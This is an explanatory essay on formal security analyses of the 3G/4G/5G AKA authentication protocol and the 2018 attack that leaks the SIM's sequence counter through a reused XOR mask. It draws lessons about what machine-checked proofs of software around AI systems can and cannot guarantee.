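# Attacks on the AKA mobile authentication protocol after formal analysis, and what they suggest about proofs of AI safety

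## The AKA protocol and what a security proof states

Authentication and Key Agreement (AKA) is the family of protocols that mobile phones and networks use to authenticate each other and set up the keys that protect calls, messages and data. The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which writes the global standards for mobile networks, designed AKA around 2000 for 3G and kept its core through 4G and 5G. By 2018 there were around five billion mobile subscribers, most of them on 3G or 4G networks, where AKA is the only authentication method the standards allow.

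3GPP wanted the protocol to hide a subscriber's identity and movements from eavesdroppers. Starting in 2001, 3GPP and later outside researchers analysed AKA with formal methods, which use mathematical proofs about a precise description of the protocol. *New Privacy Threat on 3G, 4G, and Upcoming 5G AKA Protocols* (Borgaonkar, Hirschi and colleagues, 2019) described an attack, first written up in 2018, that exposes part of a counter AKA should keep secret. The attack affects every variant of the protocol, including 5G, but does not refute any of the theorems proved in the earlier analyses.

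A security proof can be correct while the system it concerns still leaks information, because the proof establishes only what it states. The same issue now arises for artificial intelligence, since *Containment Verification* (2026) and *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) both propose machine-checked proofs about the software that surrounds and governs AI systems.

### One run of the protocol

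AKA involves three parties. The subscriber carries a phone with a SIM, the card or chip that does the cryptography. The home network is the subscriber's own operator. The serving network runs the base station that the phone is using, and usually belongs to another company when the subscriber is abroad. The phone and the serving network communicate by radio, so anyone nearby can listen and, with the right equipment, transmit. 3GPP's *TS 33.102* (2022), the standard that defines the 3G version of AKA, assumes that the links between the serving network and the home network, by contrast, are "adequately secure".

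The SIM and the home network share a permanent subscriber identity, a secret key K of 128 or 256 bits, and a 48-bit counter called the sequence number, or SQN. Each side keeps its own copy of the counter. The home network must identify the subscriber for billing, and the subscriber needs to know that the network is genuine, because a fake one could otherwise set up an apparently secure channel and read everything sent through it.

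A run begins when the phone attaches to a network or, with many operators, when its owner makes a call or sends a text. The phone first identifies the subscriber to the serving network, usually with a temporary identity. If the serving network does not recognise that identity, it requests the permanent one, which 3G and 4G phones send unencrypted. 3GPP describes this as a breach of the user's confidentiality. A 5G phone encrypts the permanent identity with the home network's public key and a fresh random number, so two encryptions of the same identity look unrelated.

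The serving network forwards the identity to the home network and requests a challenge. The home network advances its counter, draws a 128-bit random number (RAND), and feeds RAND and K into a set of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. The outputs are the response it expects from the SIM, an encryption key, an integrity key and a 48-bit mask. The home network also computes a 64-bit message authentication code (MAC) over the counter and RAND. Only someone who holds K can produce this code, so it authenticates the origin of the challenge. The phone receives RAND and a token that contains the MAC and the masked counter.

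The masking uses exclusive-or, written XOR, an operation that compares two strings of bits position by position and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ:

masked value = SQN XOR mask

With four bits instead of 48, masking a counter of 1011 with 0110 gives 1101. Applying the same mask again gives back the counter, 1011. The home network computes the mask from K and RAND. The SIM holds K and has just received RAND, so it can compute the same mask and remove it. To a listener without K, a single masked value looks like a random number.

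The SIM then makes two checks. It first recomputes the authentication code from K, RAND and the recovered counter value, and compares the result with the code in the token. If they differ, the challenge did not come from the home network or changed on the way, and the phone answers with a "MAC failure". If they match, the SIM checks that the received counter value is higher than its own, but by no more than a set margin. This second check detects replays, because an old challenge that somebody recorded and sent again still has a valid authentication code, but its counter value is out of date. The margin keeps anyone from driving the counter to its maximum in a few jumps. With the margin that 3GPP suggests, reaching the maximum would take more than 32,000 successful authentications. Actual SIMs are somewhat more lenient because challenges can arrive out of order. The standard requires that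 a SIM can still accept a counter value if it is among the last 32 generated.

When both checks pass, the SIM stores the new counter value, computes its response from K and RAND, and derives the same encryption and integrity keys as the home network. Only the response goes over the air. The serving network compares it with the expected response, and if the two match, the phone and network can protect their traffic with the derived keys. 5G adds a second check, by the home network. *A Formal Analysis of 5G Authentication* (Basin, Radomirović and colleagues, 2018) explains that this gives the home network assurance even when a serving network is dishonest. The home network sends the serving network only a hash of the expected response, from which nobody can recover the original, and checks the full response itself, so a serving network cannot falsely claim that a subscriber is present.

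The two counters drift apart in ordinary use because the home network advances its copy whenever it creates a challenge, and some challenges arrive late or never arrive. If a value fails the counter check, the phone reports a synchronisation failure and starts resynchronisation by sending a token (AUTS in the standards). The token contains the SIM's own counter, again in the form SQN XOR mask, plus an authentication code. The SIM computes this mask with a separate function, but still from K and a RAND, in this case the RAND of the challenge it has just rejected. The home network removes the mask and works out whether the SIM would accept the next number it is due to issue. If not, it verifies the code, sets its counter to the SIM's value and issues a fresh challenge. The current 5G standard, 3GPP's *TS 33.501* (2026), adopts this recovery step by referring to the older 3G document.

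### Why the counter is private

3GPP provides for masking the counter because it "may expose the identity and location of the user", although it contains no name, subscriber number or place. Values differ between SIMs and grow slowly, so someone who reads a value at one base station and a slightly higher one elsewhere the next day has probably encountered the same SIM twice.

Basin and colleagues add a reason that the standard does not spell out. The counter records how many times the SIM has successfully authenticated since it was made, which depends on the SIM's age and how much its owner uses the phone. Someone who reads the counter twice can estimate the activity in between.

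The accuracy of the estimate depends on the operator. Borgaonkar and colleagues tested major 4G operators in Germany, Austria, France and Switzerland, and found that the counter rose by exactly 1 per authentication at all of them. Most also required an authentication for every outgoing call and text. With such an operator, a rise of 40 between Friday evening and Monday morning gives a fair idea of how much the owner used the phone that weekend.

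Each operator chooses how to generate sequence numbers. An annex to 3GPP's standard describes three methods: counting, reading the numbers off a clock, or a mixture of the two. The annex warns only about plain counting, saying that the values may allow someone to trace the user over longer periods. It suggests that an operator using either of the other methods may not need the mask.

The standard also limits the mask's purpose to protection "against passive attacks only". A passive attacker only listens to the radio link, while an active attacker also transmits, for example from a fake base station that phones mistake for a real one. Borgaonkar and colleagues recall that people considered fake base stations expensive in 2000. Anyone can now build one from widely available hardware.

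### What a formal guarantee states

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof of a statement with a fixed form:

model M satisfies specification S under assumptions A.

The model is a precise description of the system. For AKA, it lists the phone, serving network and home network, the messages each can send, and what each stores between runs. The specification is the property the proof should establish, such as "the counter stays secret" or "phone and serving network end up with the same key". The assumptions are the conditions the proof relies on but does not establish. They include the threat model, which lists what an attacker can see, do and know.

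In their analysis of 5G, Basin and colleagues assumed that the channel between the serving and home networks is secure, that the key K starts out secret, and that the attacker does not initially know the counter's value but does know how it grows during the attack. They also assumed that AKA's authentication codes both protect against tampering and conceal the data they are computed from. The second property has no clear basis in the standard, whose written requirements for the codes cover only tampering. AKA computes the codes over the counter, which is secret, and Basin and colleagues warned that subscribers' privacy is at risk if the codes do not conceal it.

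A proof is attractive because it covers every run that the model allows, with any number of phones and networks in any order, rather than only the runs that someone tested. But it applies only to mathematical models. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, wrote in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that formal verification can show "only the consistency of two formal models".

Most formal work on protocols like AKA uses the symbolic model, in which messages are abstract terms rather than strings of bits. The term enc(m, k) stands for the message m encrypted with the key k, and a short list of equations defines what anyone can do with these terms. The equation dec(enc(m, k), k) = m means that decrypting with the right key returns the message. If no other equation involves enc, nobody in the model can get anything out of enc(m, k) without k, so every cipher in the model is unbreakable.

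The attacker controls the network. *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) introduced an attacker who can obtain any message in transit and is also a legitimate user, able to start and receive conversations. The modern "Dolev-Yao attacker" can also delete, delay, alter and invent messages, and is limited only by the cryptography. Dolev and Yao built a formal model because informal arguments for security "are prone to errors", and their examples support this. In one protocol, A sends B a secret encrypted for B, and B confirms by sending it back encrypted for A. An attacker who intercepts the first message can learn the secret without breaking the encryption, by sending the message on to B under the attacker's own name. B then returns the secret encrypted for the attacker. Putting the sender's name inside the encryption fixes the protocol, but adding a second layer of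 encryption to the fixed version makes it breakable again.

Symbolic proofs are appealing in large part because computers can do much of the work, but the list of equations in the model determines what the attacker can do. XOR needs several equations: order and grouping make no difference, XOR with zero changes nothing, and any value combined with itself cancels out. Basin and colleagues call XOR notoriously hard to reason about symbolically for this reason. If a model omits the cancellation rule, its attacker cannot cancel values this way, even though it is easy to do by hand. Prost (2023) points out in *Introduction à la sécurité informatique*, a set of lecture slides, that the symbolic view is also all-or-nothing. The attacker either has a secret or does not, with no probabilities or partial leaks. This works well for keys but less well for a counter, since even a few of its digits can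 be informative.

### Where a guarantee can fail

Engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for everything a proof relies on but does not establish, and *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) treats it as the main threat to the validity of any verification result. A guarantee about a real system can fail in five ways: the specification may omit something that matters, the model may omit part of the system, an assumption may not hold, the running system may differ from the model, or the proof or its checker may be wrong.

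Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Pre-QED* of a specification that omits too much. They examined OSS-Verify, a project in which the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem had AI agents write machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. The project took its specifications from fuzz harnesses, small programs that developers already maintain to test a library with random input. Each theorem states, roughly, that the harness doesn't crash on any input below 64 megabytes.

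Lim and colleagues then built a small library for reading data in pieces, with a typical harness that opens a data source, reads from it once and closes it. They proved that the harness cannot crash. A program that reads twice, as the library permits, can still run past the end of the data. With 64 bytes stored and two requests for 40 bytes each, the second read goes 16 bytes past the end, because the library checks each request against the total size instead of the bytes remaining. The theorem is true, but it covers only the harness, so someone who takes "verified" to describe the whole library has misunderstood it. Lim and colleagues expect this kind of misunderstanding to become the dominant risk as AI makes proofs easy to produce.

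More proving does not generally help here, because no computation can decide whether a formal specification captures what people have asked for in ordinary language. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) leaves that decision to authorised human judgement. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes security software that AI agents wrote along with its specifications, also relies on human review to guard against "a correct proof of a wrong specification". For AKA, translating the standards into formal goals is itself a research task, and Basin and colleagues had to work through 722 pages to do it. Smith raised the same worry in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. Smith asked what it would have meant to prove the missile warning system of 1960 correct, and answered that a program "proven correct" need not do what people intend.

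A different problem arises when a model omits part of the system, because the flaw may be in that part. Modellers have good reasons to leave things out. Loops, XOR and counters that persist from run to run are all hard to analyse with the available tools, so several models of AKA dropped the resynchronisation exchange, as the next section describes. A theorem about such a model can be correct and still cover none of the messages in that exchange. Some omissions are easy to spot from outside. For instance, OSS-Verify's model of the computer covers only programs with a single thread of execution, so its theorems do not extend to programs with several threads.

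An assumption can be false from the start, or it can hold for years and then fail. The 3G standard's assumption of a passive attacker was defensible while fake base stations were expensive, but cheap radio hardware made it untenable even though the protocol had not changed. Trust between operators has shifted as well. 3GPP's 3G standard assumes that the home network can trust the serving network with authentication data, whereas Basin and colleagues note that the designers of 5G reduced the trust the system has to place in serving networks. Because assumptions can stop holding after a proof is finished, somebody has to recheck them from time to time.

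The running system can also differ from the model. Programmers misread standards, compilers translate code incorrectly, and chips leak information through timing or power use, which most models leave out. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* states that the guarantees do not transfer if the running software deviates from the formal model. It compares the two on more than 70,000 randomly generated sequences of instructions and finds no disagreements. This is good evidence that they match, but it comes from testing, so the guarantees for the running software are no stronger than the tests. *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (2026), a survey of tools for checking a family of cryptographic systems, makes the same distinction more generally. Unless a tool extracts the model directly from the code, people can validate the match between them but have not proved it. Some projects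 prove part of the match, for example by using a compiler that comes with its own proof.

Errors in the proof itself are probably the smallest worry, at least when a computer checks it. The verifier must be sound, meaning that whatever it declares proved is true of the system as modelled. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that getting an invalid proof past a proof checker is virtually impossible, because the checker is a small piece of code that is itself verified, so it doesn't matter whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable language model wrote the proof. The proofs in OSS-Verify typically run to about 600,000 lines, and Lim and colleagues say they need essentially no human review, provided that the theorem statement, the model of the environment and the checker are right. Some of the early work on AKA was done on paper, without this protection.

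### Systems that nobody wrote down

It is easier to prove things about AKA because people wrote down its rules. The standards state what a SIM does when a code does not match or a counter is too low, and a modeller can copy these rules one by one. For a learned system, such as a language model or a program that recognises objects in images, developers choose a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, often billions. A training procedure then alters those values until the outputs score well on examples or on some other measure of success. The developers write the training code, but nobody writes the rules by which the finished system turns a particular question into an answer. A verifier can still use the trained values, which are stored in a file, as an exact model of the system. But no document sets out how the system behaves in each kind of situation, and for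 many of the properties that people care about most, such as "gives no dangerous advice", nobody has yet written a precise specification.

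## What the formal analyses of AKA proved and left out

### 3GPP's own proofs

3GPP, which designed AKA, was also the first to analyse it formally. 3GPP (2001) published two analyses as annexes to technical report 33.902, although the work is older. Siemens had presented one of them, *Formal Analysis of the 3G Authentication Protocol with Modified Sequence Number Management* (1999), to 3GPP's security group in June 1999.

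Siemens used the Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA), a notation that describes a system as a set of states and the steps allowed between them. It aimed to show that a correctly implemented AKA will not "crash" or end up in a failure scenario. Basin and colleagues describe the properties in this annex as functional, for instance that the protocol recovers after the counters of the phone and the home network fall out of sync. The analysis therefore covered whether recovery works, but not what an attacker might learn from the messages.

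The other annex, *Formal analysis of 3G authentication and key agreement protocol*, contains a short pen-and-paper security proof in AUTLOG, an enhanced version of BAN logic. BAN logic, named after its inventors Burrows, Abadi and Needham, tracks what each participant is entitled to believe. Under a typical rule, if I share a key with you and receive a message that only a holder of that key could have made, I may conclude that you once sent it. Chaining rules like this gives conclusions such as "the phone believes that it shares this session key with the network".

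Basin and colleagues consider the resulting guarantees weak. The logic does not account for participants whom an attacker has taken over, or for messages in which one kind of data is mistaken for another, and it has had soundness problems in the past. The proof also simplified the protocol by assuming that the two counters always agree and by leaving out the masking of the counter and the resynchronisation exchange. Its analysis of secrecy therefore excluded the resynchronisation message, which the 2018 attack uses. The other annex covered resynchronisation but did not examine secrecy.

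3GPP's privacy goals were also narrow. The 3G standard says that someone "eavesdropping on the radio access link" should not be able to learn a subscriber's permanent identity, whether the subscriber is in a certain area, or whether the same subscriber is using different services. These goals don't cover an attacker who also transmits. Later analysts therefore had to choose between testing AKA against 3GPP's goals and testing it against stricter ones.

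### Linking a phone to an earlier session

In *New privacy issues in mobile telephony* (2012), Arapinis, Mancini and colleagues applied the stricter test by considering an active attacker. They found that AKA's error messages let such an attacker recognize a particular phone. Koutsos explains the attack in *The 5G-AKA Authentication Protocol Privacy (Technical Report)* (2018) and shows that it also works against 5G.

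The attacker records a challenge meant for one phone and later replays it to a phone nearby. A different phone holds a different key, so the authentication code does not match and the phone reports a MAC failure. If it is the same phone, the code matches but the counter value is out of date, so the phone reports a synchronisation failure. Anyone can tell the two reports apart, so the attacker can check repeatedly for the same phone without breaking any cryptography or learning the subscriber's name or the counter. This violates unlinkability, the property that nobody can tell whether two sessions belong to the same subscriber. Koutsos notes that a similar attack worked against the French electronic passport.

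Arapinis and colleagues proposed that phones encrypt both error messages with the home network's public key, so that an outsider could not tell the two failures apart. They also proposed encrypting the permanent identity, which is essentially what 3GPP later adopted for 5G. They then checked the repaired protocol with ProVerif, an automated tool for the symbolic model, and proved unlinkability for three sessions.

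To get that far, they had to simplify AKA a great deal. ProVerif does not support XOR, so they used symmetric encryption instead. They replaced the counters with random values that the phone and the home network already share, so nothing in the model changes between sessions. They merged the serving and home networks into one party, and left out both resynchronisation and the message in which the phone sends its encrypted identity. Koutsos reviews two other symbolic analyses with similar simplifications and concludes that all three missed attacks as a result.

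The ProVerif proof was correct about its model, but the model did not include the identity message. Within a few years, *Achieving Better Privacy for the 3GPP AKA Protocol* (Fouque, Onete and Richard, 2016) showed that attackers can reuse an encrypted identity even though they cannot read it. The attacker records the target's encrypted identity and later substitutes it for the one an unknown phone sends. The home network then prepares a challenge for the target. If the unknown phone accepts the challenge, it is the target's phone, and if it reports a failure, it is somebody else's.

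By replacing XOR with encryption, the ProVerif models described a protocol that was safer in this respect than the real one. When two values are masked by XOR with the same mask, they can be combined so that the mask cancels, which proper encryption prevents. The simplest repair that Borgaonkar and colleagues later proposed for the 2018 attack is to encrypt the SIM's counter symmetrically in the resynchronisation message instead of masking it with XOR.

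### A variant offered with a proof, and its failure

Fouque and colleagues also designed a replacement, PRIV-AKA, and argued for its security in the computational model. In this model, messages are strings of bits and the attacker can be any efficient randomised algorithm, so the analyst does not have to list what the attacker can do. Proofs typically show that breaking the protocol would mean breaking the underlying cryptography. They give stronger guarantees than symbolic proofs but are harder to automate. According to Koutsos, CryptoVerif, a tool for such proofs, cannot handle protocols that keep a counter between sessions, as AKA does.

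Fouque and colleagues wanted PRIV-AKA to produce session keys that look random to outsiders, protect against impersonation of either side, and keep subscribers' information private. They also wanted roaming subscribers to keep some protection from untrustworthy serving networks. They claimed that the protocol was unlinkable and sketched a proof.

Koutsos found that the claim is false. In PRIV-AKA the home network advances its counter only when the phone's final confirmation arrives. Fouque and colleagues had reasoned that the phone's and the network's counters could get at most one step apart. An attacker can make the home network advance twice by delaying the confirmations from two separate sessions, letting the counters recover in between, and then delivering both. PRIV-AKA cannot recover from a gap of two. The phone then rejects every later challenge, which makes it easy to recognise.

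This attack works only if the home network keeps unfinished sessions open. The obvious defence is to close a subscriber's old session when the same subscriber starts a new one, but Koutsos found that this leaks information too. An attacker can hold back the last message of one session, let a second session finish, and then see whether the network still accepts the delayed message. If it does not, both sessions belonged to the same subscriber.

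The claim about PRIV-AKA was wrong for the protocol as its own designers described it, whereas Arapinis and colleagues used ProVerif to prove something true about an incomplete description. No one had checked the PRIV-AKA argument by computer, and it missed a case with several open sessions and messages arriving out of order. Such cases are hard to enumerate by hand.

Koutsos then designed another variant, AKA+, with practical limits in mind. Each session needs at most four messages and one random number from the phone, and the protocol uses only cryptographic functions that 5G SIMs already have. When the phone has no temporary identity to use, the network sends it a fresh random challenge before the phone identifies itself, so replaying an old encrypted identity no longer works. A phone with a counter problem sends the same failure message as for any other error, then includes its counter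 in the encrypted identity it sends at the start of the next session, so the protocol no longer needs a separate resynchronisation message.

Koutsos used the Bana-Comon logic for the proof. In a symbolic model, the analyst lists what the attacker can do, so forgetting an item produces a theorem about a weaker attacker. In the Bana-Comon approach, the analyst lists what the attacker cannot do and allows everything else, so forgetting an item makes the proof harder but doesn't weaken the theorem. Koutsos proved mutual authentication and a property called σ-unlinkability for any number of subscribers and sessions. The proof assumes that the SIM's one-way functions are jointly indistinguishable from random ones. It also treats the serving and home networks as one party, on the grounds that subscribers have to trust both with their privacy anyway.

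σ-unlinkability is weaker than full unlinkability, which Koutsos suspects no protocol can achieve under these constraints. A phone must reject a replayed message, since otherwise authentication fails. For unlinkability, it must also behave in the same way towards a network whose counter has drifted as towards one whose counter has not. But a genuine message from a network that has fallen behind looks just like a replay. This is a conjecture, and Koutsos has neither a proof nor a formal statement of it. Allowing both sides to generate random challenges in every session would remove the difficulty.

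The theorem is about AKA+ and does not apply to 5G AKA. Koutsos found that 5G prevents only one of the known privacy attacks on older versions, the one in which a fake base station requests the permanent identity and receives it unencrypted.

### A gap inside the home network

Researchers could look for flaws in the 5G standard while it was still being drafted, before anyone built the networks. *Security vulnerability in 5G-AKA draft* (Dehnel-Wild and Cremers, 2018) examined version 0.7.0 of the draft with Tamarin, a tool for the symbolic model that can handle values that change from session to session. In a fuller account, *Component-Based Formal Analysis of 5G-AKA*, Cremers and Dehnel-Wild (2019) note that the draft contained no explicit threat model, so they had to assemble one from its scattered security requirements.

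The 5G documents divide the home network into an authentication server and a credential store, which holds subscribers' secret keys, often in tamper-resistant hardware. Earlier standards and models treated the two as one component, but Dehnel-Wild and Cremers modelled them separately. They gave the attacker full control of the radio link and gave the channels between the networks' components only the protections that the draft required: confidentiality, integrity, authentication of each end and protection against replays. The draft did not require replies to be matched to the requests that prompted them.

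Tamarin found an attack that exploits this. The store's reply contains data derived from a subscriber's key but does not name the subscriber. Suppose the server has two requests open, one for a SIM whose key the attacker has extracted and one the attacker has started in a victim's name. If the server attaches the reply for the first SIM to the victim's session, the attacker can compute a session key that both networks treat as the victim's. The attacker could then use the network in the victim's name, and perhaps at the victim's expense, but could not read the victim's own traffic. A mix-up between two honest subscribers does no such harm, because each SIM rejects a challenge made with another SIM's key.

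The practical risk depends on details the draft left open. Most engineers would match replies to requests anyway to make the system work. In their conference slides, Dehnel-Wild and Cremers call the attack "very unlikely to happen in reality". They objected that an operator could follow the draft exactly and still build a vulnerable network, because nobody had written down that security depends on the matching.

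They compared four versions of the channels. Session identifiers stopped the attack when added between the two components inside the home network, but not when added between the serving network and the home network, where engineers might think them most necessary. They also used Tamarin to verify two alternative repairs: naming the subscriber in the replies and tying each reply to its request. They reported the problem to 3GPP and worked with 3GPP on changes to the standard.

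Cremers and Dehnel-Wild judged that a single model with everything in it was not yet feasible to analyse. They did not study privacy properties in any depth and left the details of resynchronisation to Basin and colleagues, who were working on the same protocol with the same tool. The two teams' models therefore covered different, partly overlapping classes of attack.

### The most detailed model

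Basin and colleagues began by turning 3GPP's documents into precise goals. For authentication they used Gavin Lowe's scale, because "authenticated" can mean several things. The lowest level, aliveness, guarantees only that when a phone finishes a run, the other party has taken part in the protocol at some time, perhaps with somebody else. Weak agreement guarantees that the other party has run the protocol with this phone. Non-injective agreement adds that the two agree on specified data, such as the session key. Injective agreement adds that each run on one side corresponds to exactly one run on the other, which rules out replays.

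This exercise revealed gaps in the standard before any proving started. AKA sets up a session key, but the 5G standard did not require the phone and the serving network to agree on that key, or to use a different key for each session. Without the second requirement, an attacker might get the two sides to reuse an old key and then replay recorded data. Basin and colleagues added both requirements to their list of goals.

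The model by Basin and colleagues has three parties, each in unlimited numbers. It includes real counters that persist between sessions, the comparison of counter values, the complete resynchronisation exchange and XOR, which Tamarin had only recently become able to handle. Besides controlling the radio link, the attacker can push a phone's counter upwards, extract the secrets from some SIMs and take over some serving networks. The model leaves out temporary identities, message lengths and the optional protection against the counter reaching its maximum. Basin and colleagues also treated the home network as a single party, writing that very few security properties require more detail. The attack that Dehnel-Wild and Cremers found depends on that detail, so it cannot be found in this model.

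Tamarin works backwards from a violation. To test whether a value stays secret, it assumes that the attacker has obtained the value and searches for a sequence of events that could have led there. In simplified form, the property is

for every value t that a party claims is secret, there is no moment at which the attacker knows t.

If every path backwards ends in a contradiction, the property holds for any number of sessions. If some path reaches a possible starting point, it is an attack. The search can also run forever, because no algorithm can settle all such questions. On 5G AKA, the fully automatic search failed even to show that the protocol can run to completion. Basin and colleagues helped the search by proving intermediate results, such as that a SIM's counter only increases, and by writing about 1,000 lines of Python to guide it. This code took several person-months to write. Tamarin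 then took about five hours to check all 124 lemmas, the individual statements to prove or refute.

Basin and colleagues wrote so many lemmas because they wanted to know what each guarantee depends on. They proved each property under a set of assumptions, then removed the assumptions one at a time and checked that the property failed each time. The table gives their results for the strongest kind of agreement on the session key. K is the SIM's secret key. "Key confirmation" means that the phone and the serving network each prove to the other that they hold the new session key.

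| Who gets the assurance, and about whom | Under the standard's stated assumptions | If the channel between the networks is also binding |
|---|---|---|
| Home network, about the phone | Holds if K is secret | No change |
| Phone, about the home network | Holds if K is secret and key confirmation takes place | No change |
| Serving network, about the phone | Fails | Holds if K is secret and the channel is uncompromised |
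| Phone, about the serving network | Fails | Holds if K is secret, the channel is uncompromised and key confirmation takes place |

The two failures occur even when every participant is honest. The home network sends the session key to the serving network early in the run and sends the subscriber's permanent identity in a separate message at the end. The standard did not require a binding channel, which ties the messages of a single session together, so if the two networks have two sessions open at once, the serving network may pair the key from one with the identity from the other. An attacker could then use services that the home network bills to another subscriber. The problem resembles the one that Dehnel-Wild and Cremers found, but it arises between the two networks instead of inside the home network.

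A late change to the draft introduced the problem. In version 0.7.1, the home network sent the identity together with the challenge, so the two could not be mismatched. Version 0.8.0, released in March 2018, moved the identity to the end. As far as Basin and colleagues could tell, 3GPP wanted the home network to wait for evidence that the subscriber was present before revealing the identity to a possibly dishonest serving network. If so, 3GPP weakened authentication while trying to improve privacy. As with the earlier attack, ordinary engineering may prevent the problem, since Basin and colleagues believe that operators need binding channels for reliability anyway. They proposed that 3GPP either state the assumption or make it unnecessary by repeating the encrypted identity in the final message.

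Another weakness is that, without key confirmation, an attacker can pose to a phone as a serving network, although the attacker does not learn the session key. The standard left key confirmation to whatever procedure followed AKA and did not tell phones to wait for it. Checking every later procedure was beyond the scope of the analysis, so Basin and colleagues looked for a way to make the full key confirmation exchange unnecessary. They verified with Tamarin that including the serving network's name in the challenge's authentication code is enough. A single confirming message from the serving network would also work.

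The privacy results were mixed. Tamarin proved that the permanent identity stays secret even from an active attacker, provided that the home network's private key is safe and no serving network is dishonest, so encrypting the identity achieves its main purpose. Tamarin also proved that a weak, passive attacker cannot trace subscribers. When the attacker is active, however, it automatically found that the failure-message attack of 2012 still works against the new protocol.

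These are substantial results for a standard that 3GPP was still finishing. Other engineers could reuse the model, changing a few hundred lines to test another version of AKA or a proposed amendment. Koutsos called the work the most precise symbolic analysis of an AKA protocol to date.

### Why the model could not show the counter leaking

The 2018 attack reads part of the SIM's counter from resynchronisation messages. Tamarin did not report this attack, even though Basin and colleagues had modelled the counter, the resynchronisation messages and the XOR that masks the counter.

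Basin and colleagues knew about the problem when they published, but their formal model did not capture it. Lucca Hirschi is an author of both papers, and Basin and colleagues cite a 2017 talk at the Black Hat security conference in which Borgaonkar, Hirschi and others presented the attack. Because of that talk, they recommend protecting the counter better against active attackers, either with proper encryption or with a mask that depends on a random number chosen by the subscriber's side.

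The goals they took from 3GPP are part of the explanation. The analyses require the counter to stay secret only from a passive attacker, because the standard requires nothing more. The 2018 attack needs an attacker who transmits. Borgaonkar and colleagues describe it as breaking an explicit privacy requirement, which is fair given the mask's purpose, but 3GPP had limited that requirement to eavesdroppers. A protocol could therefore meet every privacy goal in the standard and still be open to the attack.

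The published table of secrecy results has rows for the session key, the permanent identity and K, but none for the counter. The counter's secrecy may still have been tested, since the table summarises a much larger set of lemmas. Borgaonkar and colleagues say only that the earlier analyses did not focus on it. A test would probably not have revealed the leak anyway, because of how the model represents numbers.

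Tamarin has no built-in notion of a 48-bit number. Basin and colleagues represented a counter value roughly as a pile of identical tokens, with one more token for each increment. This is enough to add one to a counter and to tell which of two counters is higher. The model also includes the cancellation rule for XOR, so if the attacker obtains two counter values hidden by the same mask, the mask cancels:

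(SQN₁ XOR mask) XOR (SQN₂ XOR mask) = SQN₁ XOR SQN₂

The model's attacker can get no further than this, because the model has no equation connecting XOR with the tokens. The attacker therefore can't break down the right-hand side or deduce anything about either counter from it.

With actual numbers, an attacker who knows that the counter rose by one can work out its last binary digit from the XOR of the two values. In binary, 4 is 100 and 5 is 101, and their XOR is 001. The next pair, 5 and 6, is 101 and 110, with an XOR of 011. XOR shows which digits changed, and adding one to an odd number causes a carry, so the result is 1 when the lower number is even and larger than 1 when it is odd. The model has no rules about individual digits or carrying, so an attacker in it cannot draw this conclusion. Borgaonkar and colleagues give this missing arithmetic as one reason Basin and colleagues missed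 the attack.

Secrecy in the formula above is also all-or-nothing. The 2018 attack recovers only the lowest digits of the counter, but those are the digits that show recent use of the phone. Because the attacker never obtains the whole counter, the counter could still qualify as secret, even in a model with binary arithmetic.

Borgaonkar and colleagues point out that earlier analyses could still have detected variants of their attack that trace a phone without working out its counter. But Basin and colleagues had used Tamarin to model only one privacy scenario, built to capture the failure-message attack. That attack had already shown that an active attacker can trace subscribers, so finding another way to trace them would not have changed the result. A table that lists a property as violated doesn't show how many separate flaws are responsible, and repairing one may leave the rest in place.

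Borgaonkar and colleagues later adapted the model to look for the leak directly. Without the necessary arithmetic, they still could not analyse the secrecy of the counter itself. Instead, they used Tamarin to check whether the attacker can obtain the XOR of a counter with its successor, and limited the analysis to two sessions. Tamarin automatically found the attack on the existing protocol and proved that this value stays secret under each of their three proposed repairs. They could choose this check because they had already worked out by hand why the value matters.

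## The 2018 attack: the flaw, the experiments and the design choices behind it

Ravishankar Borgaonkar and Lucca Hirschi discovered the attack and tested it with Shinjo Park and Altaf Shaik. Borgaonkar, Hirschi and colleagues (2017) described it in *New Adventures in Spying 3G & 4G Users*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas on 26 July. The next day, Hirschi (2017) presented *Cryptographic Flaw in the AKA Protocol* in Stockholm to the GSMA, the association to which most of the world's mobile operators belong. The researchers submitted the full paper on 30 November 2018, and it appeared in 2019.

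Operators therefore heard about the problem while 3GPP was still drafting the first 5G standard. Borgaonkar and colleagues also reported it to 3GPP, to the equipment makers Ericsson, Nokia and Huawei, and to the operators Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone UK. The standard kept the vulnerable message anyway.

### A mask used twice

The SIM computes the mask for a resynchronisation reply from its key K and the random number in the rejected challenge. It adds no randomness of its own, so it computes the same mask if it receives the same challenge again.

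Suppose that somebody replays an old challenge to a phone twice, and that the SIM's counter goes up by one in between. With four bits instead of 48, a mask of 1010 and counters of 0110 and 0111, the replies are

0110 XOR 1010 = 1100

0111 XOR 1010 = 1101

XORing the two replies cancels the mask and gives 0001, the XOR of the two counters, so the lower counter must have ended in 0. If the counter had instead gone from 0111 to 1000, the replies would have been 1101 and 0010, and their XOR would have been 1111. That result means the carry changed every digit, so the lower counter must have been 0111. Counters that are further apart reveal higher digits in a similar way. The attacker never needs to know the mask or K.

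Using an XOR mask twice is a well-known mistake in cryptography, but it is easy to miss here because each part of AKA works as intended. The SIM recognises the replayed challenge and refuses to authenticate, and the mask depends on a key that the attacker doesn't have. But the refusal message itself leaks information. Borgaonkar and colleagues attribute the leak to missing replay protection. The challenge contains a counter that shows whether it is fresh, but nothing makes the SIM's reply to a replay different from its previous reply.

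3GPP tells serving networks to use each challenge only once, except when resending one that got no answer. As long as everyone on the radio link follows this rule, an eavesdropper will not normally see two different counters under the same mask. The mask then protects against passive attackers, as 3GPP intended, but an attacker with a fake base station can ignore the rule and reuse a challenge.

### The experiments

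Borgaonkar and colleagues tested the 4G networks of nine operators (three German, three Austrian, two French and one Swiss), partly to find out whether an outsider could obtain challenges meant for somebody else. In AKA the network must send a challenge before the phone has proved anything, so anyone who presents a subscriber's identity receives one. Most of the operators set no limit on how many challenges they would send, and the researchers received about one new challenge per second. One operator stopped sending them after three consecutive failures. Borgaonkar and colleagues doubted that such limits would be enough, and noted that blocking suspicious requests risks cutting off real subscribers.

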